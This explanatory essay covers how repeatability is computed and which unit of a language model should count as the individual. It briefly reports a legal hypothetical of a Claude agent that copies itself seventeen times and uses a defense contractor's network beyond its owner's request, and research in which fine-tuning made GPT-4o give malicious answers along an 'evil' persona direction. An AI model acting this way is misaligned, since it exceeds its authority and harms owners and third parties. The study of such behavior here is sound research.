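# Defining the individual when estimating repeatability for language models

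## What repeatability measures and why it needs many individuals

Repeatability is the share of variation in a set of measurements that comes from lasting differences among the things measured, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. Behavioral ecologists estimate it by observing each animal in a group several times. They treat a repeatable behavior as evidence of animal personality, as when the fish that are bolder than their neighbors today are still bolder next week. In *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues (2026) place repeatability in a wider family of statistics, the intraclass correlations (ICC). According to Nakagawa and colleagues, its first users were engineers who wanted to know how accurately a machine filled bottles or cut screws.

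Researchers have more recently begun applying the same statistic to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the models personality questionnaires and behavioral tests many times and check whether the answers hold steady. Steady answers alone do not establish repeatability. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, describes running one prompt 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different completions with standard software, but only one with modified software. Repeatability cannot be calculated from those 1,000 identical answers, because they all come from a single model and don't show whether another model would have answered differently.

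### The calculation

Two quantities enter the definition. The among-individual variance, V_A, is the variance of the individuals' true average scores in the population they stand for. The within-individual variance, V_W, is the variance of repeated measurements around one individual's own average. Repeatability, R, is the first as a share of the total:

R = V_A / (V_A + V_W)

Repeatability (R) is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same individual. At R = 0, knowing which individual produced a measurement does not help predict it. At R = 1, all measurements of the same individual are identical, and individuals differ from one another. Nakagawa and colleagues call repeatability a measure of "relative, not absolute, consistency".

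Nobody observes a true average, so V_A needs an estimate. The classical route is a one-way analysis of variance, which Lessells and Boag (1987), in *Unrepeatable Repeatabilities*, set out for ornithologists. Take k individuals with n measurements each. The mean square among individuals, MS_A, is n times the sum of squared distances between each individual's average and the grand average, divided by k − 1. The mean square within individuals, MS_W, is the sum of squared distances between each measurement and its own individual's average, divided by k(n − 1). MS_W estimates V_W directly. MS_A does not estimate V_A, because an average of a few noisy measurements is itself noisy; its expected value is V_W + nV_A. Subtracting the noise gives

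V_A = (MS_A − MS_W) / n

and therefore

R = (MS_A − MS_W) / (MS_A + (n − 1)MS_W).

Here are two invented groups of four animals. The figures are meters traveled in each of three trials.

| Animal | First group: trials | Average | Second group: trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7, 4, 7 | 6 | 6.1, 5.8, 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 6 | 7 | 5.9, 6.2, 5.9 | 6.0 |
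| 4 | 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 6.2, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.1 |

In the first group, the grand average is 6, and the animals' averages differ from it by −3, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so MS_A = 3 × 14 / 3 = 14. The squared differences between each measurement and its own animal's average add up to 16, so MS_W = 16 / 8 = 2. Then V_A = (14 − 2) / 3 = 4 and R = 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, so two thirds of the variance is among the animals.

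The animals in the second group all behave alike, and the spread around each animal's average is a tenth of what it was in the first group. MS_W is 0.02, and MS_A is also 0.02 because the small gaps between the averages are no larger than trial-to-trial noise would produce. V_A and R are therefore zero, even though each animal is very consistent, because nothing distinguishes the animals from one another. If all twelve figures were exactly 6.0, both variances would be zero and R would be 0/0, which is undefined. R would also be undefined for four language models that all gave the same answer every time.

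An estimate is negative when MS_A is smaller than MS_W, which happens when the individuals' averages lie closer together than expected by chance. The sensible interpretation is that the data show no among-individual variance.

Lessells and Boag found that several authors had used the mean squares as if they were the variances, computing MS_A / (MS_A + MS_W). This gives 0.88 instead of 0.67 for the first group above, and 0.5 instead of zero for the second. A study of laying dates in Eurasian sparrowhawks had reported the wrong quantity. The mistaken formula gives 0.83 for males and 0.64 for females, while the correct repeatabilities were 0.63 and 0.23. Readers can often catch the error by calculating R from the ratio F = MS_A / MS_W. With equal numbers of repeats, R = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n). When the numbers are unequal, n is replaced by n₀ = (N − Σnᵢ²/N) / (k − 1), where nᵢ is the number of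 measurements on individual i and N is their total. This coefficient is slightly smaller than the average number of repeats.

The sparrowhawk data also show how much repeatability depends on the grouping. When Lessells and Boag grouped laying dates by territory, ignoring which bird was living there, repeatability was 0.07 and not distinguishable from zero. The formula can be applied to any grouping, but the result measures something different for each one.

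Most researchers now fit a mixed model instead of working from mean squares. In its simplest form it reads

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is measurement j on individual i, β₀ is the population average, αᵢ is the individual's lasting deviation from it, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The model treats αᵢ as a random effect, meaning that the individuals count as a sample from a wider population whose deviations have variance V_A. Software estimates V_A and V_W together, copes with unequal numbers of repeats, and usually stops at zero where the older method goes negative. It also takes in further terms, such as the time of day or a second layer of grouping; these change what belongs in the numerator and denominator.

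Estimating repeatability requires many individuals, not just many repeats, because V_A is a variance across individuals. Each individual contributes one draw to it, however many times someone measures that individual. With one individual, k − 1 is zero and MS_A is undefined. With four, MS_A can be calculated but can depend heavily on one animal. Removing animal 1 from the first group leaves three animals with MS_A = 3, MS_W = 2.33 and R = 0.09, down from 0.67. More trials on those three would estimate their averages more precisely but wouldn't show how common animals like the missing one are.

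### A real case, and what counts as high

Rickward, Santostefano and Wilson (2024), in *Among‐individual behavioural variation in the ornamental red cherry shrimp, Neocaridina heteropoda*, ran 273 trials on 53 shrimp, with up to three repeats of each of two tests. In the open-field test, they released a shrimp from a tube in the middle of a bare tank and tracked it by video for four minutes. For the distance traveled, the among-individual variance was 0.616 and the within-individual variance was 0.368 (in standardized units), so the repeatability was R = 0.616 / 0.984 = 0.626. Some shrimp consistently traveled farther than others. The second test added a shelter and a patch of food. For the time a shrimp took to reach the food, the among-individual variance was estimated at zero and the within-individual variance at 0.995, so nearly all the variation came from the same shrimp being quick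 on one day and slow on another.

R can be low because individuals vary a lot from one occasion to the next, like the shrimp that were erratic in reaching the food, or because they differ little from each other, like the steady but interchangeable animals in the invented second group. Meal size in dairy calves is close to a real example of the second case. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* (Carslake, Occhiuto and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 57,196 records from an automatic milk feeder used by 48 calves. Feeding rate had a repeatability of 0.50, but meal size only 0.03. The feeder dispensed at most two liters per feed, and the middle half of the meal-size figures fell between 1,995 and 2,054 milliliters. Nearly all the calves drank close to the full allowance at almost every feed, which probably accounts for most of the low figure. R alone can't distinguish this case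 from the shrimp's, but V_A and V_W in the original units can, which is a good reason to follow the advice of Nakagawa and colleagues and report every variance component beside the ratio.

Carslake and colleagues also distinguish R from what they call predictability, the spread of one animal's behavior around its own average. Each calf has its own predictability, and one calf can be more predictable than another. Wuerz and Krüger (2015), in *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, stress that repeatability is always a measure of a population, so it makes no sense to say that one finch has a repeatability of 0.6.

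A behavior's repeatability can also vary with the animals' age, the test setting and the time between measurements. Wuerz and Krüger estimated R for general activity at 0.57 when their finches were subadults and at 0.10 when the same birds were about a year old, although the two confidence intervals just overlap. Among the cherry shrimp, most of which took both tests, R for track length was 0.63 in the bare tank and 0.18 in the tank with shelter and food, where the camera could follow them only part of the time. Rickward and colleagues suspect that their high values are partly due to the shortness of their study, since R tends to decline as observations move further apart.

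Researchers must also decide which differences between individuals should count. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, imagines animals that seldom leave their home patch, with some patches richer in food than others. An animal on a rich patch scores high at every trial, so the patch's effect contributes to V_A just as an inborn trait would. A researcher who corrects for patch gets a lower R. Wilson accepts both estimates, provided the researcher makes clear which population each describes, but warns that neither explains why the individuals differ.

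Carslake and colleagues compare their results with a meta-analysis of 759 estimates from 114 animal studies, which found a mean repeatability of 0.37. Against that mean, the repeatability of the shrimp's track length is high and that of the calves' meal size is very low. But most of the estimates used measurements taken within a year, and the most common design measured each animal twice. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a later meta-analysis, found lower means for tests of cognition, between 0.15 and 0.28, so an R of 0.3 would be rather good for a cognitive test but unremarkable for a behavior.

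### The parts of a language model

An animal has one body, so an ecologist can mark it and find it again, but a language model can be described at several levels, each with its own name.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They define one model, so copies with the same weights are the same model even if they run in different data centers.

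A checkpoint is a model's weights as saved at one point in training or released in one dated version. Developers save many checkpoints during a training run and may release several versions under one product name, so a name such as "Claude" can refer to a series of checkpoints.

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. A high temperature makes them more even, a low one shifts them toward the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. In theory temperature 0 removes all chance, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that commercial services still return varying answers at that setting. The main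 cause, which Willison (2025) highlights in a blog post on the lab's work, is that server load varies. This changes how many requests the server processes together, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

Engineers can remove the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, with each request. Repeating a request with the same seed returns the same text even above temperature 0, but the software runs about a third slower on average. Engineers can also prevent users from changing the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* notes that this model no longer accepts sampling parameters. Part of a language model's within-individual variance therefore depends on configuration, which an outside researcher may not control. If the software always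 returns the same output for the same request, V_W for that request is zero by construction, and researchers can measure how much the behavior varies only by changing the wording, task or context.

A conversation is one run of a model on one continuous context, which is all the text so far that the model takes into account. The model's weights do not change during the conversation, so continuity comes from the text. Traditionally, the user's software resends all of this text with each new message. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce an alternative in which the company's server stores the conversation and the software sends only what is new. A new conversation starts without the old text unless a memory feature supplies it.

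The system prompt is text that a developer or business places before the user's first message to set the model's behavior, such as its tone, its task and the subjects it should avoid. Users often don't see it.

A persona is a character that a model adopts, with recognizable dispositions. It may be the model's default, such as the courteous assistant most users meet. A prompt can also elicit a persona ("answer as a gruff sea captain"), or developers can train one into the model. One set of weights can produce many personas.

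A deployment consists of the weights served to users, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the serving software, and any memory or tools, such as web search. A bank's help desk and a tutoring app may run the same checkpoint and still be different deployments.

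## Candidates for the individual: weights, checkpoint, conversation, persona or deployment

To calculate repeatability for language models, a researcher has to choose one of these parts as the individual. The formula gives a result for any of them, just as it did for territories in place of sparrowhawks, so a plausible result does not confirm that the choice was sensible.

The calculation sets four requirements for the unit treated as the individual. Researchers must be able to identify the unit again, because they have to assign every measurement yᵢⱼ to the right individual i. They must be able to measure it more than once, because with n = 1 the denominator k(n − 1) is zero and they can't separate lasting differences from passing ones. Other units of the same kind must exist, because V_A is a variance across units. The units in the sample must also be at least partly independent of one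 another.

Independence is easy to neglect because software will estimate repeatability whether or not the units are independent. If the units share an origin, and the lasting deviations of any two of them have a correlation ρ, the expected variance among them is V_A(1 − ρ) instead of V_A. For example, a population with V_A = 4 and V_W = 2 has a true repeatability of 0.67, but if ρ is 0.5, a sample will show an among-individual variance of about 2, and R will come out near 0.5. An ecologist who caught only siblings would make this mistake, and so would someone who tested four models built on one base model and reported how much language models differ in general. The estimate could still be right for the narrower population of models built on that base.

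None of these requirements involves a mind. Most writing on what counts as one language model is by philosophers looking for a mind, or something close to one, but their candidates for the individual are nearly the same as the statistician's.

### Model, hardware or conversation

People who chat with a language model usually have the impression of talking to something. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what that something is. He looks for an entity that does the processing behind the replies, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has the coherent beliefs and desires it appears to have. He calls these "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether anything mental is going on.

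The obvious candidate for the individual is the model, meaning the function that the weights define. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers rejects it for three reasons: a model is an abstract object that could exist without any computer running it, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

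Physical machines do not correspond one-to-one with conversations. A service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many other conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore turns to virtual entities. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also runs on machines around the world. Customers can put things into the cart and find them there later, and nobody concludes from the scattered hardware that the cart is unreal.

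The simplest virtual entity is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. But some services change models partway through a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of GPT-5, which could send one message to a quick model and the next to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a chain of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before it. Congdon broadly agrees but doubts that threads have clear boundaries. In principle, an engineer could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon would expect the text to stay coherent.

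The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any subject lasts through the conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor has read a full transcript of the earlier visits, but they are still different doctors. Birch thinks a chatbot's replies are no more closely connected than this, and he calls the user's feeling of a continuing companion the "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and different recent experiences, whereas the model's weights stay fixed and the transcript is its only input. A closer comparison would be one doctor whose brain returns to exactly the same state before each visit. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also argue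 against Birch that a character could plausibly have a mind, even when several model instances help produce it.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing how the software works. For every token it processes, a model computes and stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values. A key works like an index entry, and the matching value holds the content. To produce a later token, the model compares a new vector, the query, with all the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match it best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links between earlier and later tokens attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 uses 64,000 streams (8 heads per layer × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

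Some of a model's internal state during a conversation resembles a plan. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had Claude write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". They found that a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line, and that it steered the words that followed. The transcript did not yet contain the word, so it was an incomplete record of the model's state.

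The same mechanics lead Beckmann and Butlin to disagree with Chalmers about threads. A second model cannot use the first one's keys and values. It must process the transcript from the start and build its own, which may encode a different upcoming rhyme. They conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. When the same model moves to another server, it usually rebuilds the keys and values too, but they are almost identical, so the instance can plausibly survive the move.

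### Personas

A virtual instance can also change character partway through a conversation. Chalmers reports hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin ask whether Aura and the ordinary assistant might be different individuals.

According to the persona selection model, a theory by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, a language model learns to predict text by inferring what kind of character is writing and continuing in that character. Later training keeps the range of characters but makes one of them, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others.

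Beckmann and Butlin group the evidence under three hypotheses about a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait.

The first hypothesis, that a single persona vector can shape behavior in nearly every context, has good support. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later work traced the change to a shift in activations along an "evil" or "toxic" direction. Adding to the activations along that direction produced the bad behavior, and subtracting suppressed it.

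The second is that persona vectors form a persona space with few dimensions. The evidence comes from one study, by Lu and colleagues (2026), on three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, had it answer questions in character, and averaged its activations for each role. They then found the directions along which the 275 averages varied most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important one, the Assistant Axis, runs from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like demon and nomad. The roles fall along it in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

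The third and most speculative hypothesis is that persona space contains separate regions where a model tends to settle and which it does not easily leave. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three: the assistant, the evil persona and Aura. For instance, models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on risky sports advice moved in closely similar directions. In their own small experiment, they took an Aura conversation with Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored keys and values for the model's past replies toward the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it.

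If such regions exist, there are two further views of the individual. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the stretch of one conversation that stays in one region, so a conversation that drifts from assistant to Aura contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery that produces a given persona wherever it appears, so every Aura conversation with one model belongs to the same Aura. On this view, someone whose account is deleted and who then coaxes Aura out of the same model again has recovered the old companion. A drawback of the instance-persona view is that a new mind would begin with full access to another mind's past. The model-persona view has to count many conversations as one mind, even though they share no memories and may contain contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open.

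Researchers can bring out a persona by prompting, by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Cheng (2026), in *Persona Without Substrate*, objects that Beckmann and Butlin's argument relies on an assumption that is common in the literature but that nobody has defended, namely that all three methods reach the same thing inside the model. In experiments on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, Cheng found that the directions obtained from prompts did not line up with the directions in which fine-tuning moved the model. Combining personas by adding vectors also followed different rules from combining them in training. Cheng concludes that a persona has an identity only together with the method that produced it, and that Beckmann and Butlin's three views describe three different objects. Both models are far smaller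 than frontier models, which may behave differently. Whether or not Cheng is right, as a precaution, a cruel persona from a prompt and one from fine-tuning should count as two units until measurements show that they behave alike.

### Self-descriptions and legal responsibility

Models can also describe themselves as one kind of thing or another. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reports that *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) distinguishes six coherent framings of an AI's self: the weights, the instance, the collective (roughly all the instances together), the lineage (the succession of versions), the character, and the "scaffolded" or situated system, which includes the tools and memory around the model. Douglas and colleagues tested whether models can take up these framings and whether this affects their behavior. Loi points out that a boundary is not real just because a model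 adopts it. But if a sentence in the prompt about what the model is can change its answers, a researcher has to hold that sentence constant or vary it on purpose.

Lawyers need to count AIs for a different reason, to trace an act to whoever is responsible for it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent in 2030 whose owner has accepted its offer to improve the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network, and it is unclear whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues separate "thin" identity, which connects an AI's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent that did it. To establish both, they propose the "A-corp",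 a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. Each of its official acts carries a digital certificate. They expect AIs with common goals to gather in the same A-corp, because sharing control with AIs that have other goals would put its money and computing power at risk.

A legislature could create A-corps by decree and make them identifiable, but it could not make them independent. Even if the law treated a thousand A-corps as separate defendants, they would be a poor sample of AI behavior if they all ran on one company's model.

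### Why the best candidate for a mind can be a poor unit

The conversation, whether defined as a thread or a virtual instance, has the most support among the philosophers, but it is hard to measure repeatedly. An ecologist can put a fish back in its tank and test it again the next week, but a conversation contains everything said earlier in it, including the first test. A researcher who wants a second measurement has two options.

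One option is to continue the same conversation, so that the first test and its answers are still in the context during the second. If the model has just described itself as cautious, it may give another cautious answer to match the earlier one. The two measurements would then agree partly because the first test influenced the second.

The other option is to branch, which means saving the transcript at some point and running many separate continuations from it. No branch contains another's answers, so the model can't copy them. But on the virtual-instance view, the branches are arguably different individuals that share a past. The researcher is re-identifying a transcript each time, so the resulting R describes how strongly a saved context determines what comes next. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure the persistence of one individual over time.

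Another difficulty is that fresh conversations with the same weights, settings and opening prompt all begin with the same expected behavior, so V_A is zero at the start by construction. Any lasting differences must develop later, from chance word choices or from what users write. Clonal animals are a similar case, since they start life with the same genes.

Chalmers's objections to the model, however, do little to weaken the case for using it as a unit of measurement. A model does not change during a conversation, which helps anyone who wants to find the same thing at every test. It behaves differently in different contexts, but this means only that V_W, the within-individual variance, is large, and the formula already allows for that. A unit's average can differ from other units' averages even if the unit has a large within-individual variance or no beliefs at all.

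Loi also distinguishes recognizing a character from identifying its bearer. Regular users may find an unfamiliar passage "so Claude", but a human parodist or another company's model can write that way, and Claude can be told not to. Researchers therefore need to identify their units from records, such as a file, a version name or the text of a prompt. If they label a conversation "evil persona" because its answers are cruel, and then measure cruelty, the personas will differ by definition and R will be high whatever the model does.

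### The candidates against the four requirements

Weights do well on the first two requirements. Anyone with a copy of an open model can confirm that the file has not changed, and can start as many new conversations as the budget allows. These conversations don't change the weights, so the model doesn't get used to a test as animals do. There are many other models to compare, although few at the frontier. However, the models are not fully independent, because developers train on overlapping text and often start from the same base models.

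Researchers can identify and retest a checkpoint in the same way, but checkpoints from one training run share most of their history, and ρ for two neighbors may be close to 1. Researchers would then learn almost nothing from a sample of fifty about how much language models differ from each other, though they could learn how much a behavior shifts during training. Successive releases of a product are further apart, but they are hardly random draws from a population, because they come in order and each often builds on the last.

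Whether personas can serve as the individual depends on how broadly the term is defined. Beckmann and Butlin reserve it for stable profiles like the assistant, and treat a prompted Charles Darwin as a shallower role. They note that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed deeply into the character does not. Under this strict definition there are three known personas, too few for a useful estimate of variance. A looser definition that includes prompted characters allows an unlimited number, but the population then depends on which characters the prompt writer chooses. A list that includes demons and ghosts will probably give a larger V_A than a list of twenty office workers. The same role played by two models does not count as two independent personas either, because the order of the roles was very similar across the models Lu and colleagues studied.

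A deployment is what users interact with, and researchers can test it as often as the operator allows. It is harder to confirm that they are testing the same deployment each time, because the operator can change the hidden prompt or the model version without notice. Many deployments also share a checkpoint, so they are not fully independent of each other.

| Unit | Can researchers identify it again? | Can they measure it repeatedly? | Are there others of its kind? | Are the units independent? |
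|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes for open models; otherwise through the provider's version name | Yes, in new conversations | Many, but few at the frontier | Partly; they share data, methods and base models |
| Checkpoint | Yes, by date or training step | Yes, while it remains available | Many per training run, fewer releases | Hardly, within one run |
| Conversation | Yes, by its transcript | Only by continuing or branching it | Unlimited | Yes, within one model, if started separately |
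| Persona | Yes, by its prompt or training method | Yes, in new conversations | Unlimited if prompted; three candidates in the strict sense | Depends on how someone chose the list |
| Deployment | Only while its configuration stays the same | Yes, if the operator allows it | Many, often hidden from outsiders | Partly; many share a checkpoint |

The table omits hardware because outside users cannot tell which machine answered them, and because two machines running the same weights should behave almost identically.

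### Is one model an individual or a population?

Psychologists who give questionnaires to language models have run into the same problem from another side. Their usual tools were made for samples of people. One is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items of a test belong together. For a test with J items,

alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores),

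where every variance is taken across respondents. Another is factor analysis, which groups items according to how they correlate across respondents. With a single respondent all of these variances are undefined, for the same reason that V_A is.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between treating a model as an individual and treating it as a population, which they trace to Löhn and colleagues (2024) and Sühr and colleagues (2025). If a model is an individual, a study needs a sample of models, and nobody has established what a proper sample would be. If a model is a population, researchers have to create individuals within it, for example by prompting it with different personas, and the results may depend on which personas they pick.

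Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual, in line with common practice, and therefore leave out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, five times each, and counted how often an answer stayed the same after a small change to the prompt. When they replaced a colon with a question mark, most models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time on average. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer only 28% of the time on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B only 19% of the time on the sexism scale. These percentages measure consistency within a model and are not repeatabilities.

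Despite their caution about treating the 17 models as a sample, Jung and colleagues also correlate scores across them, finding, for example, a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. The models are not very independent, since five are Qwen models and four are versions of Gemma 3. Jung and colleagues also used correlations across models to compare the questionnaires with behavior, such as the wording of reference letters for men and women. Models with lower sexism scores tended, if anything, to write more sexist letters, so even a highly repeatable questionnaire score might not show how a model behaves in use.

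A language model can legitimately be treated as one individual or as a population of personas, but the two treatments answer different questions. A model treated as one individual has an average and a spread but, like a single finch, no repeatability (R). Treating it as a population makes it possible to estimate R, which then describes how much the personas differ.

### Choosing the unit to fit the claim

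The choice of individual depends on the claim a researcher wants to make, so it isn't necessary to find the one true individual before calculating anything. If the claim is that language models differ lastingly in how readily they give in to a user's mistaken objection, the individual is a set of weights, and each set needs testing in many separate conversations. For a claim that some releases of a chatbot are consistently quicker than others to refuse medical questions, the individual is a checkpoint, which here is a dated version of that product.

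A researcher who claims that conversations with the same opening message settle into lastingly different tones is treating each conversation as an individual. To support the claim, the researcher would have to let many conversations develop, then branch each one and see whether its branches resemble each other more than they resemble the branches of other conversations. A game studio might want to claim that the characters it has written for one model keep their differences in boldness from scene to scene. The individuals would then be personas, and the result would hold for that model and that sort of character. A consumer agency that claims some banks' chatbots reliably disclose fees more often than others would have to treat each deployment as an individual, even if every bank has licensed the same model.

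A repeatability estimate can mislead when the claim is about a different unit from the one used in the calculation. Suppose the game studio finds R = 0.8 across fifty characters played by one model. This shows that its prompts produce distinct and steady characters. It doesn't show that language models have repeatable personalities, because that claim needs a sample of models and the studio has tested only one. A second studio using another model might find the same R, and the two models could still have identical averages, with no variance among models.

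## How biologists choose the unit for clones and groups

Biologists often study organisms that, like language models, are hard to count. One set of genes can produce thousands of separate bodies, much as one set of weights can run thousands of conversations. Some animals act together so closely that researchers treat the group as an individual.

### Fish with identical genes

The Amazon molly is an all-female species of fish. Sperm from a related species triggers its eggs to develop, but the male's DNA does not enter the offspring, so each young fish is a genetic copy of its mother. If lasting differences in behavior came only from genes and surroundings, mollies raised under the same conditions should have a V_A close to zero.

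Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this prediction on 94 fish from one clonal strain, born to seven sisters. They divided each brood among three treatments. Some fish lived alone from birth, behind sponge walls that let water and smells through but blocked sight and contact. The others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four before living alone. At seven weeks, each fish took four tests, one every other day. In each test, software measured how far the fish swam in five minutes in a bare round tank.

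Repeatability was 0.35 for the 31 fish isolated at birth (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52), 0.35 for the 31 that spent a week with other fish, and 0.29 for the 32 that spent four weeks. These values are close to the mean of 0.37 for animal behavior. The team later corrected the paper because they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, report that smaller fish were in fact slightly more active, but that the main findings still hold.

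To find out when the differences arise, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues moved newborn mollies into identical separate compartments and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). They started with 40 fish and obtained complete records for 26. The team dropped four fish because two had jumped into their neighbors' compartments and it could not verify which fish was which.

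On the first day after birth, hourly swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 (0.48 to 0.80). This figure compares hours within a single day, so it isn't comparable to the 0.35 from tests spread over a week. Fish that swam faster than the others in week one still tended to do so in week ten, which is better evidence of lasting differences. The differences between fish also grew with age, and repeatability rose. Laskowski and colleagues suspect causes before birth, such as the mother's hormones, chemical marks on the DNA, or chance events in development, but they can't rule out small differences in experience between birth and the move to the compartments.

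In a larger study, *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks and divided the variance in behavior among mothers, individual fish and changes within each fish. Mothers accounted for 66% of the variance in swimming speed and individual fish for only 6%. For time spent near a shelter, mothers accounted for 2% and individuals for 27%. A researcher who ignored the mothers would attribute their share to the individual fish and get a repeatability of about 0.7 for speed, while one who compared only fish with the same mother would get about 0.17. Both figures are legitimate, as with the food patches in Wilson's example.

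Gallagher and colleagues found lower repeatabilities for speed than earlier molly studies did, and they think this is probably because they used more mothers. They may be right, although Laskowski and colleagues looked for an effect of the mother and found none among their eight mothers.

Near-identical animals do not always show lasting differences. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, compared 188 crickets from five highly inbred lines with 50 from an outbred line. The repeatability of distance traveled was 0.15 in the inbred crickets and 0.41 in the outbred ones, and the inbred crickets had about a third of the among-individual variance. That variance was close to zero in three of the five inbred lines. The test is imperfect because the other two lines may have interbred with outsiders at some point and the team had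 collected the data for other purposes. It is still a good reason not to assume that the lasting differences found in mollies occur in every clone.

Sweep and colleagues write the usual theory as V_A = V_G + V_PE, where V_G is the variance due to genes and V_PE is the variance due to "permanent environment", meaning surroundings whose effects last at least as long as the measurements. In a clone raised under uniform conditions, V_G is zero and V_PE should be small. The mollies' V_A must therefore come from unnoticed differences in their surroundings or from something the equation omits, such as chance in development. Either way, the genotype and the body are separate levels, because genetically identical bodies can still vary.

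These experiments cannot show how much one molly clone differs from another. Bierbach and colleagues tested 94 fish but only one genotype.

### Stems and clones in plants

Botanists call everything that has grown from one seed a genet, and a part of it that can live on its own a ramet, such as a strawberry plant that has rooted from a runner. Oborny (2019), in *The plant body as a network of semi-autonomous agents*, adds a level between them, the fragment, which is a set of ramets that are still connected. The connections soon die in species called splitters, but they last in integrators, whose ramets keep sharing water and nutrients. Researchers can cut a ramet's connections to test whether it can live independently.

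Genets can be enormous. Oborny mentions a quaking aspen genet that covers about 81 hectares and may be more than 10,000 years old. Its trunks make up a forest, but someone counting genets would count them all as one plant.

Botanists often cannot tell by eye which stems belong to the same clone, or genet, so they use genetic tests. *Mating portfolio and neutral mechanisms are primary causes of genet-ramet frequencies*, a 2026 study of salt-marsh cordgrass, reports that 935 samples came from 223 genets. Genets can differ greatly in size. *Long‐term demography and spatial genetic structure reveal mechanisms* describes a hectare of sassafras trees with 31 genets, of which 16 had a single stem and the largest had 102. A random sample of stems from that hectare would come mostly from a few large genets.

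Botanists do not all count the same unit in genetic studies of clonal plants. According to *The use of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium in clonal plant systems*, which surveys these studies, some include every stem they sampled, others include one stem per genotype, a few give results for both, and some do not make clear which they did.

Even when everyone agrees on the unit, repeatability can refer to a single measurement or to an average. Foresters working with cloned trees report both. In a trial of nine poplar clones at six sites, *Genotype-environment interaction and stability of fiber properties and growth traits* gives a repeatability of 0.36 for fiber width in individual trees and 0.93 for the clones' averages. The difference arises because averaging removes noise. *Across-rotation genetic analysis and multitrait selection in a cloned cross*, a study of eucalyptus, uses the formula

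repeatability of a clone's average = V_clone / (V_clone + V_error / r),

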